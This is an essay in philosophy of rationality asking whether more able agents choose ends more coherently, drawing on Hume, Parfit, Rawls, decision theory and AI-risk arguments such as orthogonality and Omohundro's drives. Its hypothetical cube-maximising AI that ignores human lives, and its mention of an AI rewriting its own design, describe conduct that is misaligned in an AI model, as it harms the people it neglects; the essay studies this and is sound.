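# Intelligence and the Rational Use of Time: Do Smarter Agents Choose Their Ends More Coherently or More Arbitrarily?

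## What the question asks

An intelligent agent (any person, animal or machine that acts on what it wants and believes) is good at finding things out and getting results. Philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers disagree about whether it is also good at deciding what to do with its time. Some think that agents become more consistent in what they want as they become more able, while others think they become less consistent. A third view, which the philosopher Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that ability has little effect on an agent's choice of ultimate goals, so a brilliant mind could spend its existence on something every human would find pointless. They disagree partly because the word "rational" covers several properties that an agent can have or lack separately.

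In a hypothetical case, a woman with a gift for mathematics and languages spends ten years composing chess problems, which are positions with a set task, such as forcing checkmate in two moves. She earns enough to live on and harms nobody, and at the end she has a few dozen compositions that a small circle of experts admires. Her friends think she wasted the decade. The novelist Vladimir Nabokov was a similar case. *Nabokov* (Hesse, 2014) recounts that he once worked for months on a single problem, and *Nabokov, chess composer* (Colodro, 2018) quotes the passage of his autobiography in which he regrets spending so much of his most productive years on chess instead of "verbal adventure".

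In the other case, the agent is a machine. *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligent AI, describes an AI whose only objective is to make as many tiny titanium cubes as it can. Suppose this machine could also cure diseases, but would do so only if a cure led to more cubes. It is hard to say what mistake the machine or the chess composer has made, though many people take the cube example to mean that the machine is stupid and fails to grasp how good happiness feels.

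### The terms

Intelligence is the ability to work out what is true and what would bring about a given result, across many kinds of problem. Many AI researchers use the word in a similar way. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and computer scientists, and condensed their recurring features into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places that statement among the definitions closest to consensus. The definition rates agents on how well they achieve many sorts of goals, but it takes the goals as given and does not rate them.

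Other entries in the collection are less neutral. Stoddard's list of the marks of intelligent activity includes "social value", which would make the cube machine less intelligent, by definition, than a machine that cures diseases. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, in pursuit of goals. By that definition, a highly intelligent agent could not waste its time. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter call any such clause about resources "either superfluous, or wrong". A thin definition is also preferable because including good judgement about ends or time in the meaning of "intelligence" would settle the question by definition. Bostrom likewise reserves the word for skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and distinguishes it from richer notions of rationality.

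Instrumental rationality is choosing means that serve one's ends, given one's beliefs. In Way's example in *Instrumental Rationality*, someone who has decided to give up smoking acts rationally by no longer buying cigarettes, and would act irrationally by taking no steps at all. The qualification about beliefs matters in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), in which a drinker who wants a gin and tonic reaches for a bottle of petrol that she believes is gin. Her action fits her ends and her beliefs, so the mistake is in her belief.

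This involves epistemic rationality, which means believing what the evidence supports. If the bottle reeked of petrol, the drinker's belief that it held gin was unreasonable. If the label and the smell were right for gin, her belief was false but reasonable. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, retell a similar case from John Broome, in which Lois has no way of knowing that her fish contains salmonella. It seems wrong to call her irrational for eating it. The distinction matters when judging whether someone wasted their time, because a person can lose ten years to a project that all the available evidence favoured at the start.

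A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental end is something it wants for what it leads to. The same activity can be either: one person learns carpentry because she needs a table, and her neighbour learns it because he enjoys the work. *Orthogonality*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, contrasts a worker who makes titanium cubes to feed a family with a machine that wants the cubes for their own sake. The worker would stop if the pay stopped, but the machine would carry on. An instrumental end can be criticised on the grounds that it won't get the agent what it is after. That criticism doesn't apply to a final end, unless the agent has other final ends that suffer from it.

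The opportunity cost of a stretch of time is the value of the best thing the agent could have done with it instead. Suppose the composer values a year of chess problems at 8, a year of writing novels at 6 and a year of practising law at 3. The opportunity cost of a year of chess is then 6. The 3 is not added, since she could not have filled the same year with both alternatives. She gains by choosing chess, because she values it above its opportunity cost. Nabokov's regret amounts to the opposite ranking, made in hindsight.

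Opportunity cost depends on what someone values. If only cubes count, the machine loses almost nothing by spending a year making them and neglecting medicine, because curing patients produces no cubes. But the loss in human lives may be greater than in any other year in history. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, so opportunity cost alone cannot determine whether the machine is wasting its time.

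### Four different complaints

Someone who calls an agent's use of time irrational may mean that the agent chooses poor means to its ends, that its ends or preferences conflict, that its ends are arbitrary or worthless by some outside standard, or that it divides its time and thought badly between tasks.

Poor means are the easiest to recognise. If the composer wants to publish sound problems but never checks them for an unintended second solution, she fails by her own standard. So does a cube machine that files each cube by hand when it could build a factory. But a slow method isn't necessarily a poor one. Way points out that flying may be the best way to get from London to Paris, but a traveller can still sensibly take an indirect route to visit friends. Similarly, a composer who refuses to let a computer search for positions may want the pleasure of finding them herself, in which case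 her slow method serves a second end.

Wanting incompatible things is not in itself a fault. In another of Way's examples, you want to finish a paper tonight and also want to see a film that is showing for the last time. You can't satisfy both desires, but it isn't irrational to have them. It would be irrational to intend to do both while believing that you can't. Likewise, the composer may long to write novels as well as chess problems without being incoherent. She becomes incoherent if she intends to finish a novel by spring, believes that this will take every evening, and also intends to give every evening to chess. Kiesewetter and Worsnip list further conflicts of this kind, such as believing that one ought to do something but not intending to do it (akrasia), and preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, a pattern that researchers look for in formal tests of consistency.

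They call such faults failures of structural rationality, which concerns how an agent's attitudes fit together. Substantive rationality concerns whether the agent responds well to the reasons it has. An observer can detect a structural fault without having an opinion on whether chess is worth doing. The cube machine has little room for structural faults because it has only one final end. Even in the richer version of the example, the AI's preferences don't conflict. It has many kinds of preferences, satisfies most of them with the energy of a few stars, and uses the remaining stars to make cubes.

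Nabokov's regret over the time he spent composing chess problems could have several explanations. He may have ranked chess above writing when he was young and changed his mind later, in which case his preferences conflicted at no single moment. He may have thought all along that he should be writing, and composed problems anyway. Or he may not have noticed how many hours he was spending on them. Only the second explanation is clearly a case of conflict. Some of the time he counted as lost to writing also contributed to it, since he built the novel *The Luzhin Defense* around a chess grandmaster.

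The complaint that ends are arbitrary or worthless confuses two ideas. In an example of Way's, you choose between the beach and the mountains. Both are worth a visit, so your choice may be arbitrary without being worthless. An end can also seem worthless to others without being a whim. *Orthogonality* gives the example of a talking bird that loves vanilla seed and could not will itself to prefer chocolate. The bird does not freely choose its taste, and no argument would force every other mind to share it. If "arbitrary" means that no argument would force every mind to share an end, the cube machine could call human ends arbitrary too.

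Calling an end worthless requires a standard that does not come from the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts theories that base an agent's reasons on its desires with theories that base them on what has independent value. Its test case is a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. His intention to press the button coheres with his desire. Desire-based theories imply that he ought to intend to press it, while a value-based theory presumably implies that he ought not to. Philosophers also disagree about whether falling short of such a standard should be called "irrational", since several, including Broome, reserve that word for incoherence.

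An agent can still be criticized for dividing its time badly even if it does each task well. The composer might spend three months polishing a problem that satisfied her after a week, while neglecting better ideas. The machine might spend a century perfecting its factory design when an adequate one could have been producing cubes from the first year. Deliberation also takes time, so an agent can fail by thinking too much as well as too little. This failure is worth separating from a poor choice of means, though time could be counted as one more resource, because an agent may reason faultlessly about every question it takes up and still have taken up the wrong questions. Even pursuing consistency can be a bad use of time. Kiesewetter and Worsnip cite the philosopher Gilbert Harman's point that nobody seems irrational for declining to clutter her mind with the endless trivial consequences of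 what she already believes.

It is easy to describe versions of both agents that are open to only one complaint, that their ends are worthless. Suppose the composer loves chess problems for their own sake and ranks them above everything else open to her, after as much reflection as the decision deserved. She checks her positions, makes no conflicting plans, and stops polishing a problem when starting a new one would add more. Suppose the machine builds excellent factories, pursues its one goal, and thinks for exactly as long as further thought yields more cubes. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the machine as understanding the world without flaw, and as able to understand itself fully and modify itself freely.

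The remaining charge applies differently to the composer and the machine. According to the same page, a human absorbed in such a pursuit could probably be argued out of it, with further reflection, in favour of something that felt more meaningful. If the argument works, it is probably because the composer has other ends, such as friendship or the wish to be useful, that her friends can appeal to. In that case, their complaint that chess is worthless was at least partly a complaint that it conflicts with things she cares about. The machine has no such ends, so the charge against it has to rest on the outside standard alone. Bostrom's thesis about intelligence and goals concerns agents of this kind. He claims only that an odd pattern of concern need not be unintelligent, and leaves open whether it might be irrational in some richer sense.

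### Which way ability could push

Greater ability seems most likely to help with means. Working out what would bring about a result is part of intelligence, and Bostrom expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to recognise the true instrumental reasons for its actions. But an agent can know the best means and not take it, and he allows that even a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains. Ability also gives an agent more methods to choose from, and so more chances to choose the wrong one, which a beginner who knows only one way to compose a problem cannot do. A clever person can also find better excuses for the method she already likes.

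The considerations are more evenly balanced for conflict between ends. An able agent should notice contradictions that a less able one misses, and work out which of its plans can't succeed together. But it may also have more to reconcile. Bostrom remarks that very complex motivations might be impossible for a very unintelligent system because they require memory. If so, a more able agent can have a larger and messier collection of ends. The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) makes the related point that humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, and are often inconsistent and self-undermining, with objectives that change over time.

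Whether greater ability leads an agent to worthier ends depends on what makes an end worthy. If some ends really are better than others, and thinking can reveal which, then an agent that is good at finding truths should be good at finding these, and might act on them. If there are no such truths, or if an agent can know them and remain unmoved, ability does not make worthy ends more likely. It might even make odd ends more common, because a creature that can secure its food in ten minutes instead of a whole day has time left for pointless goals.

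An agent that thinks faster can decide more quickly how to divide its time and can better predict which task will be worth the effort. It also sees more options and consequences to think about. Because it can do more with its time, it may also give up more by choosing one task over another. Suppose the composer were more gifted but made the same choice. The best alternative she passes up would be worth more to anyone who values what those gifts could have produced. Her friends would see a bigger waste, although she reasons no worse than before. Whether she also gives up more by her own ranking depends on whether she cares about any of the new things she could do.

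## Whether an end can itself be irrational

The complaint that the chess composer wasted ten years on something worthless assumes that a final end can be a mistake. The best-known denial comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume held that we can use reason only to trace relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and to discover what causes what. Neither moves anyone to act without an existing desire. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he must pay, and he wouldn't care about the total if he didn't care about his debts. Hume infers that reason can't hold anyone back either, since only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse, and reason alone can't produce one.

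Hume's other argument is that desires and emotions, which he calls passions, do not represent anything. A belief can be false because it is about how things are, but anger is a state a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, and can't contradict the facts. So a passion can be called unreasonable only when a false belief accompanies it, either because the passion rests on something that doesn't exist or because the person misjudges causes and picks means that won't work. Someone who longs for a fruit because she thinks it delicious will stop longing for it once she learns that it isn't. If no false belief is involved, Hume thinks reason has nothing to correct, even in a man who would rather let the whole world perish than have his finger scratched.

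By this test, the composer's friends could show that she is wrong if she composes because she expects to become famous, but not if she composes because she loves the work. Hume can also explain why their advice might still sound like reason to her. Calm desires, such as benevolence and the love of life, cause so little commotion that people mistake them for reason. Her sober conviction that she ought to do something useful would be another desire, competing with her love of chess.

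The weak step in Hume's argument is from "a desire can't be false" to "a desire can't be open to rational criticism". Intentions can't be false either, but someone who intends to spend every evening on a novel and also every evening on chess is clearly irrational, so truth is not the only standard of rationality. This example doesn't show that a single final end can be irrational, because the fault is a conflict between two intentions. A critic of Hume needs a standard that a single end could fail, and has to explain where that standard comes from.

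In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) defines a person's good by the plan of life that the person would choose after full and careful deliberation. Someone can fall short of this standard while believing himself fortunate. But the definition doesn't specify any particular ends. Rawls imagines an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, and whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. He accepts that, by this definition, counting grass is the man's good.

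Rawls does so reluctantly. He would first look for another explanation, such as an aversion to company that the man acquired early in life and avoids facing by counting grass. He also assumes that the man can enjoy nothing else and that nobody can change this. The composer doesn't meet that condition, because she could probably enjoy other things. Rawls's conclusion is only about what is good for the grass counter, and leaves open whether counting grass has any value from anyone else's point of view.

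### Future Tuesday Indifference

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that some patterns of concern are irrational even when they rest on no false belief. In an interview with the magazine *Cogito*, Parfit (1995) described an imaginary person who gives every part of his future the same weight, except that he does not care about pains or pleasures on future Tuesdays. He would choose great agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Monday or Wednesday.

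Parfit sets up the case so that the man passes Hume's tests. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, that he will be the one who suffers it, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. Parfit still considers him irrational because he prefers the agony for falling on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it, even though its being much worse is a reason not to.

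Parfit criticizes concerns that draw an arbitrary line between equal pains or equal people. He imagines, for example, a man who cares greatly about strangers within a mile of his home and very little about those a quarter of a mile further out. He doesn't object to desires merely because they are odd. He thinks nobody is irrational for loving cold showers or hating the squeak of chalk, and he considers it an excellent whim to want there to be parsley on the moon, an example he borrows from Thomas Nagel.

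The Tuesday case is therefore weaker evidence against the composer than it may seem. The man compares two pains, and Tuesday's is worse in the one respect that matters. Chess problems and novels differ in many ways, and many of those differences could be reasons to prefer either one. Parfit comes closer to her case when he suggests that it may be irrational to want to stay down a cave for longer than anyone else. But that judgment depends on a view about which achievements are worth wanting, which the Tuesday argument doesn't provide.

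A follower of Hume could deny that the Tuesday man is irrational, and Sharon Street argues for this view in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). According to Richard Chappell's summary in his blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she argues that the man seems less irrational once his life is described in detail. Suppose his preferences change at midnight, so that he minds the pain when Tuesday comes. His earlier selves then plot to make the Tuesday self suffer, and the Tuesday self tries to undo the plot. It is almost as if a new agent took over his body once a week, so the objection to scheduling the operation for Tuesday becomes partly a moral one.

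Street's alternative is a man called Indy, who doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. Perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history, he becomes as detached from pain each Tuesday as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. It makes sense for Indy to book a painful operation for a Tuesday, since he won't suffer in the ordinary way.

Chappell objects that this changes the example. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. His preferences may then depend on how the pain feels rather than on the date itself. To separate these, Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine would make him feel the Tuesday suffering in full, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday so that he doesn't detach himself.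 If he picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. Otherwise, he no longer looks sensible.

This seems right about Indy, but Indy is not the man Parfit described. It is less effective as an argument that Parfit's man makes a mistake, because Chappell acknowledges relying on the same intuition as Parfit. Street, whose subtitle refers to "ideally coherent eccentrics" and "the contingency of what matters", defends the wider view that an agent's reasons depend on what that agent already values, so a perfectly consistent eccentric makes no error. Her view implies that a perfectly consistent Caligula who values torture would have a reason to torture people. Anyone who finds that incredible has grounds for rejecting the view, though those grounds also rest on intuition.

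### Reasons and the agent's own motives

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from her existing motivations. These include her loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as her desires. In his view, deliberation can correct false beliefs as well as find means. In his example, a drinker who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink it, although she thinks she does. Deliberation can also use imagination, as when someone pictures the life she thought she wanted and finds that she would hate it.

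Williams tests this on Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing else he cares about would lead him there. If he still has a reason to join, it is an external one, and Williams thinks external reasons don't exist. He argues that a reason must be something the person could act on. Owen could act on this one only by acquiring a new motivation, which he can't reach by reasoning from the motivations he has. A critic may call such a person selfish or cruel, but that is different from calling him irrational.

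If Williams is right, the composer's friends are making a claim about her psychology. If she wants to be useful to people, she may have failed to see that this wish gives her a reason to give up chess, but if she has no such wish, she has not overlooked a reason of this kind. John McDowell replied that people sometimes come to see a reason correctly through upbringing or something like a conversion, without deducing it from what they cared about before. He and Williams disagree about whether the agent must be able to arrive at a reason through her own reasoning, or whether it is enough that someone with the right sensibility could see it.

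The American Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard also objected to Hume. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she argued that a Humean can't even keep the rule that people should take the means to their ends. A rule can guide someone only if she could break it. Suppose the composer says she wants to publish sound problems but never checks them. If her end is whatever desire she acts on, then soundness wasn't her end, and she has broken no rule. She has failed only if she committed herself to sound problems and the commitment still holds when she would rather go to bed. Korsgaard concludes that the rule applies only if people treat their ends as worth pursuing, so instrumental rationality can't be the only kind of practical rationality.

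The *Treatise* partly supports her. Hume calls a bad choice of means unreasonable only where people deceive themselves about causes and effects, and he says it isn't contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is the lesser good. Someone who knows which step they need to take but doesn't take it has made no false judgement, so Hume seems to have no way of calling them unreasonable.

But a defender of instrumental rationality can distinguish what a person intends from what she most wants at the moment. The composer's fault is then that her conduct doesn't match her intention, and she could fix it either by checking her work or by dropping the intention. This requirement of consistency applies whether or not sound chess problems are worth having. Korsgaard's conclusion would also give the composer's friends less than they want, because the composer already treats her problems as worth the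 effort, and showing that she is wrong to do so would take a further argument.

### How people come to have ends

The arguments so far begin with an agent who already has ends. People also acquire new ends, and it is puzzling how they could do this rationally. If the composer took up chess because she expected it to make her happy, chess looks like a means to happiness, but if she took it up for no reason, her choice looks arbitrary.

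In *Choosing Ends* (1994), the philosopher David Schmidtz argues that an end can be final even when a person has good instrumental reasons for adopting it. He describes "maieutic" ends, from the Greek word for midwifery, which people achieve by acquiring other ends. For example, a student who wants a career can achieve that end by training as a doctor and coming to care about healing patients for its own sake. When she later treats a patient, she does it to heal him rather than to have a career. Her reason for pursuing this new end therefore differs from her reason for adopting it.

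This means we can criticise a final end on instrumental grounds when someone adopts it. If the composer wanted something that would hold her interest for decades, and chess problems were likely to bore her within a year, she chose badly. But this criticism depends on what she wanted, so on Schmidtz's account Hume's question arises again about that earlier end. At some point we reach a maieutic end, such as finding something to live for, that she simply has.

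Harry Frankfurt's *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992) argues that final ends are useful because they make purposeful activity possible. A person who wanted nothing for its own sake would have no use for any means, and so would have nothing to do. Frankfurt infers that someone choosing an end should consider what it would be like to pursue it, as well as how good it would be to achieve it. A splendid result that takes one afternoon may give a person's life less purpose than a modest result that takes years of varied work. A finished chess problem may be worth little to the world, but composing it exercises memory, taste and invention. There is less to be said for counting blades of grass, both as an activity and for its result.

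People can follow this advice only up to a point. The composer can't start loving chess by deciding that loving it would fill her evenings well, and Frankfurt himself held that people often can't control what they care about. But she can join a chess club or study old problems and see whether she develops an interest.

An arbitrary selection can be entirely rational when there is no reason to prefer one option to another. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing an option, which requires a reason to prefer it, from picking one, which does not. A shopper facing a shelf of identical tins of soup has no reason to take one tin over another, but she would rather have a tin than none, so she picks. If she tossed a coin, she would still have to pick which tin goes with heads. It would be foolish to go home hungry, like Buridan's ass, the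 donkey in an old philosophical example that starves between two equal piles of hay.

Rawls believes that the principles of rational choice likewise don't single out one best plan of life, and that they leave a great deal for the person to decide. But ways of life differ more than tins of soup do. If the composer were strictly indifferent between chess problems and carpentry, a small prize for carpentry should lead her to choose it, but it might not. She may have no ranking of the two, which is different from ranking them equally. An end that starts out arbitrary also needn't stay that way. After ten years of practice, she has skills and friends in the chess world that give her good reasons to continue, even if she once picked chess over carpentry for no reason.

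### Whether ability changes ends

None of this shows that a more able person would have different ends. Thomas Nagel's essay *The Absurd* (1971) may suggest that she would, since it ties doubt about one's ends to a capacity that most animals lack. Nagel first rejects some familiar reasons for calling life absurd. One is that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He argues that if this is so, then by the same token nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that what we do now won't matter then.

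Nagel argues that human life is absurd because two unavoidable features of it clash. People take their lives seriously, but they can always step back and see that this seriousness rests on standards they can't defend without relying on those same standards. A mouse can't step back, so its life isn't absurd. If it could, its life would become absurd, because it would still have a mouse's purposes, which it couldn't abandon, along with doubts it couldn't answer.

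The mouse in this example becomes more reflective without changing its purposes. Stepping back also doesn't favour one end over another. If the composer gives up chess for medicine because chess seems arbitrary when she steps back, she can step back from medicine in the same way. Nagel doesn't think she needs to give up either. Justifications come to an end within ordinary life, and a person with a headache needs no further argument for taking an aspirin. He recommends returning to one's life with a sense of irony. Someone might lose heart instead, but that would be due to her temperament and wouldn't follow from Nagel's argument. Self-reflection is also only part of intelligence, and someone could be brilliant at finding things out but seldom examine her own purposes.

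The better case for a link between ability and ends comes from what Rawls calls the Aristotelian Principle. Other things equal, people enjoy using the abilities they have developed, and enjoy it more as the ability grows or the activity becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess, and someone who can do algebra will generally prefer it to arithmetic. Rawls presents this as a psychological law about how desires change. As a child matures and develops her abilities, she loses interest in the simpler things she used to enjoy.

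Rawls pictures activities arranged in chains, in which each activity uses all the skills of the one before it and adds more. People tend to move up whatever chain they are on. They stop when the strain of further training cancels out the extra enjoyment, or when going higher would take time and energy they need for a chain they prefer. This is why most people tie their shoelaces in a plain way, although a prisoner with empty hours might invent elaborate ways of doing it. If practice brings pleasure too slowly, which Rawls takes as a sign of lower innate ability, people give up early and never acquire the desires that come with harder activities.

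So if the principle is true, greater ability leads people to more complex ends. But Rawls says the principle doesn't imply that a rational plan contains any particular aims. Chess composition is far up its own chain, and a gifted woman who spends ten years on it behaves much as the principle predicts. Other people's opinions might pull her towards something more widely useful, since Rawls thinks people struggle to believe in what they do unless others appreciate it. But he adds that one community of shared interests is normally enough, and the composer has her small circle of experts.

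The evidence for the principle is thin. Rawls postulates it, then appeals to everyday experience, the play of children and animals, and the likelihood that natural selection favoured creatures who enjoy a challenge. He calls it a tendency that other inclinations can override. He also has no general measure of complexity, so he can rank two activities only when one includes the skills of the other. And the principle doesn't apply to his own example of the grass counter, who can solve hard mathematical problems but enjoys none of them.

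### From "pointless" to "irrational"

The friends' complaint against the composer can now be set out as an argument:

1. Composing chess problems is a worthless end.
2. Nobody has a reason to pursue a worthless end.
3. Anyone who pursues an end that she has no reason to pursue is irrational.

If all three are true, she is irrational. Each of them needs a different piece of theory.

The claim that her end is worthless needs a standard of value that doesn't depend on what she wants. If "worthless" only means that her friends don't care for chess, the claim may be true, but their tastes give her no reason to stop. Hume denies that reason could discover such a standard. Rawls's definition makes chess good for her if it would have a central place in the plan she would choose on full reflection. Parfit believes in a standard independent of her wants, and some moral realists expect intelligent minds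 to converge on it, but it isn't obvious that chess would fail it. He counts the wish to create certain kinds of beauty as no less rational than self-interest, and composers of chess problems consider their best work beautiful.

To conclude that someone has no reason to pursue an end because it is worthless, one must assume that reasons do not depend on her motives. Parfit accepts this inference, since he thinks it irrational to desire something that is in no respect worth desiring. Williams accepts it only where the composer could reach the same conclusion from what she already cares about, and on Street's view a consistent eccentric can have reasons to pursue an end that everyone else finds worthless. Frankfurt raises a problem even for those who agree with Parfit, because pursuing an end can be good for a person even when achieving it is worth very little. The friends might instead claim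 that the composer has some reason to compose but more reason to write novels. They would then need a ranking of the two activities that applies to her whatever she prefers, and a principle that she must do whatever ranks highest.

If being rational means responding correctly to one's reasons, an end can be irrational because there is no reason for it. Philosophers such as Broome reject this conclusion because they reserve "irrational" for attitudes that conflict with each other. Even on the broader meaning, the composer is irrational only if she could have known better, unlike the woman who ate the contaminated fish. Parfit uses "irrational" for anything open to rational criticism, which comes in degrees. That makes the conclusion easier to reach, but the friends would then have shown only that the composer's choice is open to some criticism, as most choices are.

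They could avoid nearly all of these commitments if the composer herself believed that chess problems were worthless and that she ought to stop. She would then be acting against her own judgement, and Korsgaard's account explains why that is a fault, since adopting an end involves treating it as worth pursuing. The argument would need no independent standard of value. It would apply to Nabokov if he thought at the time that he should have been writing, but not to the grass counter, who has no such doubts. However, it would show only that the composer's attitudes conflict, and she could remove the conflict by giving up chess problems or by coming to think more highly of them.

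## What consistent preferences require, and whether ability brings them

The composer's friends had their strongest case when her own attitudes conflicted. Decision theorists have an exact account of what it takes for preferences to be consistent. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed it in the 1940s by asking when a single numerical scale can describe all of an agent's choices. Some AI researchers have since argued that any sufficiently able agent will come to have preferences of this kind.

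### The axioms and the theorem

The theory is about choices between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery too. A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ≻ B means that it strictly prefers A. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the four axioms in roughly this form:

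1. Completeness: for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent has a view on every pair of options, even if its view is that they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. An agent with an intransitive cycle breaks this axiom.
3. Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. The agent will risk the worst outcome for a good enough chance of the best one, but not for a poor enough chance.
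4. Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same chance of something else into both options doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

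EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If the composer's values for a year of chess problems (8), novels (6) and law (3) are treated as utilities, a lottery that gives her chess with probability p and law otherwise has an expected utility of 8p + 3(1 − p), which equals 6 when p is 0.6. She would therefore give up a guaranteed year of novels for this lottery if the chance of chess were above 60 per cent. She doesn't need to have any numbers in her head to choose this way. The numbers describe her choices, and they would do so equally well if we doubled them all or added ten to each.

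Rawls's grass counter can satisfy all of these axioms. If an hour of counting has a utility of 10 for him, an hour of mathematics 2 and an hour of company 1, and he accepts and refuses gambles accordingly, his preferences are consistent. Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays also has consistent preferences if he treats agony on a Tuesday and agony on a Wednesday as different outcomes with different utilities. Yudkowsky (2017) argues for expected utility in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, but accepts that coherence doesn't determine what to value or how much.

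### A day lost to switching

Suppose the composer's preferences form a cycle. She would rather work on a novel than answer letters, rather compose a chess problem than work on the novel, and rather answer letters than compose. Each switch takes her 10 minutes, because she has to clear the desk and find her place, but she prefers each new task strongly enough to accept the delay.

Suppose a woman prefers reading a novel to answering her letters, chess to the novel, and the letters to chess. She starts on the letters at 9:00, then switches to the novel at 9:10, to chess at 9:20, and back to the letters at 9:30. Each switch was to something she preferred, but she now has the same letters to answer and 30 minutes less to answer them in. If she carries on like this, she will use up a 10-hour day in 20 cycles without writing anything.

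She would probably stop well before the evening, if only because the last switch would leave her no time, but one cycle is enough for the argument. She would rather have her letters and ten hours than her letters and nine and a half, so one cycle leaves her worse off by her own ranking. No utility function fits her choices either, since the letters would need a higher utility than chess, chess higher than the novel, and the novel higher than the letters.

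This is a money pump in which the agent loses time. In Yudkowsky's version, a man with cyclic preferences over pizza toppings pays a penny to change his slice, then accepts free exchanges until he has the original slice again. Yudkowsky notes that someone might not mind losing the penny, since another person now has it, and suggests counting the time spent moving slices instead, which nobody gains. Any of the six strict rankings of three toppings would prevent the loss, and the argument doesn't favour any one of them.

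The composer looks only one step ahead. A more careful planner could see where the switches lead and refuse to start. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore developed money pumps meant to exploit even agents who know in advance every trade they will face.

### The argument from waste to coherence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) used this kind of loss to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. A section of his paper *The Basic AI Drives* has the title "AIs will want to be rational". His argument has three steps:

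1. An agent that violates the axioms wastes time, money or other resources by its own standards.
2. A sufficiently able agent notices the waste.
3. It then repairs itself, until it behaves as an expected-utility maximiser.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of his lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who drives in circles. He thinks markets and natural selection correct such faults only when a rival is already taking advantage of them. A machine that can examine and rewrite its own design has reason to look for every weakness, including those nobody has exploited yet. He adds that it would remove them only if doing so did not take too many resources.

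Agents can also waste resources without going in circles. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. The administrator can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could save two more lives and have $900,000 left by buying the machine instead. To avoid such mistakes, he must act more or less as though he put one consistent price on a life.

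The same reasoning applies to hours. If the composer will spend a whole day on a tiny improvement to one problem, but won't spend an hour on an equal improvement to another, she could get more of what she wants from the same week. She loses out even if nobody exploits her, and she could correct the mistake without changing what she cares about. This is probably the most persuasive part of the case for coherence, but it assumes that she has a single thing to maximise, or at least a settled view of how much of one thing she would give up for another.

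### What the theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the first step is much weaker than AI researchers have supposed. He denies that an agent must be following a dominated strategy if no consistent preference ordering fits its behaviour. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives a typical statement of the claim he rejects. A strategy is dominated if another one open to the agent would be better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

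Thornley checked the theorems that people cite for this claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms to utility functions and doesn't concern losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that lose money whatever happens, but they restrict only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument behind his examples, does concern dominated strategies. However, its proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent needs such preferences to avoid loss.

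Some commenters on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that the theorems do exist, and that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness. The disagreement is partly about the word "theorem". Yudkowsky describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist.

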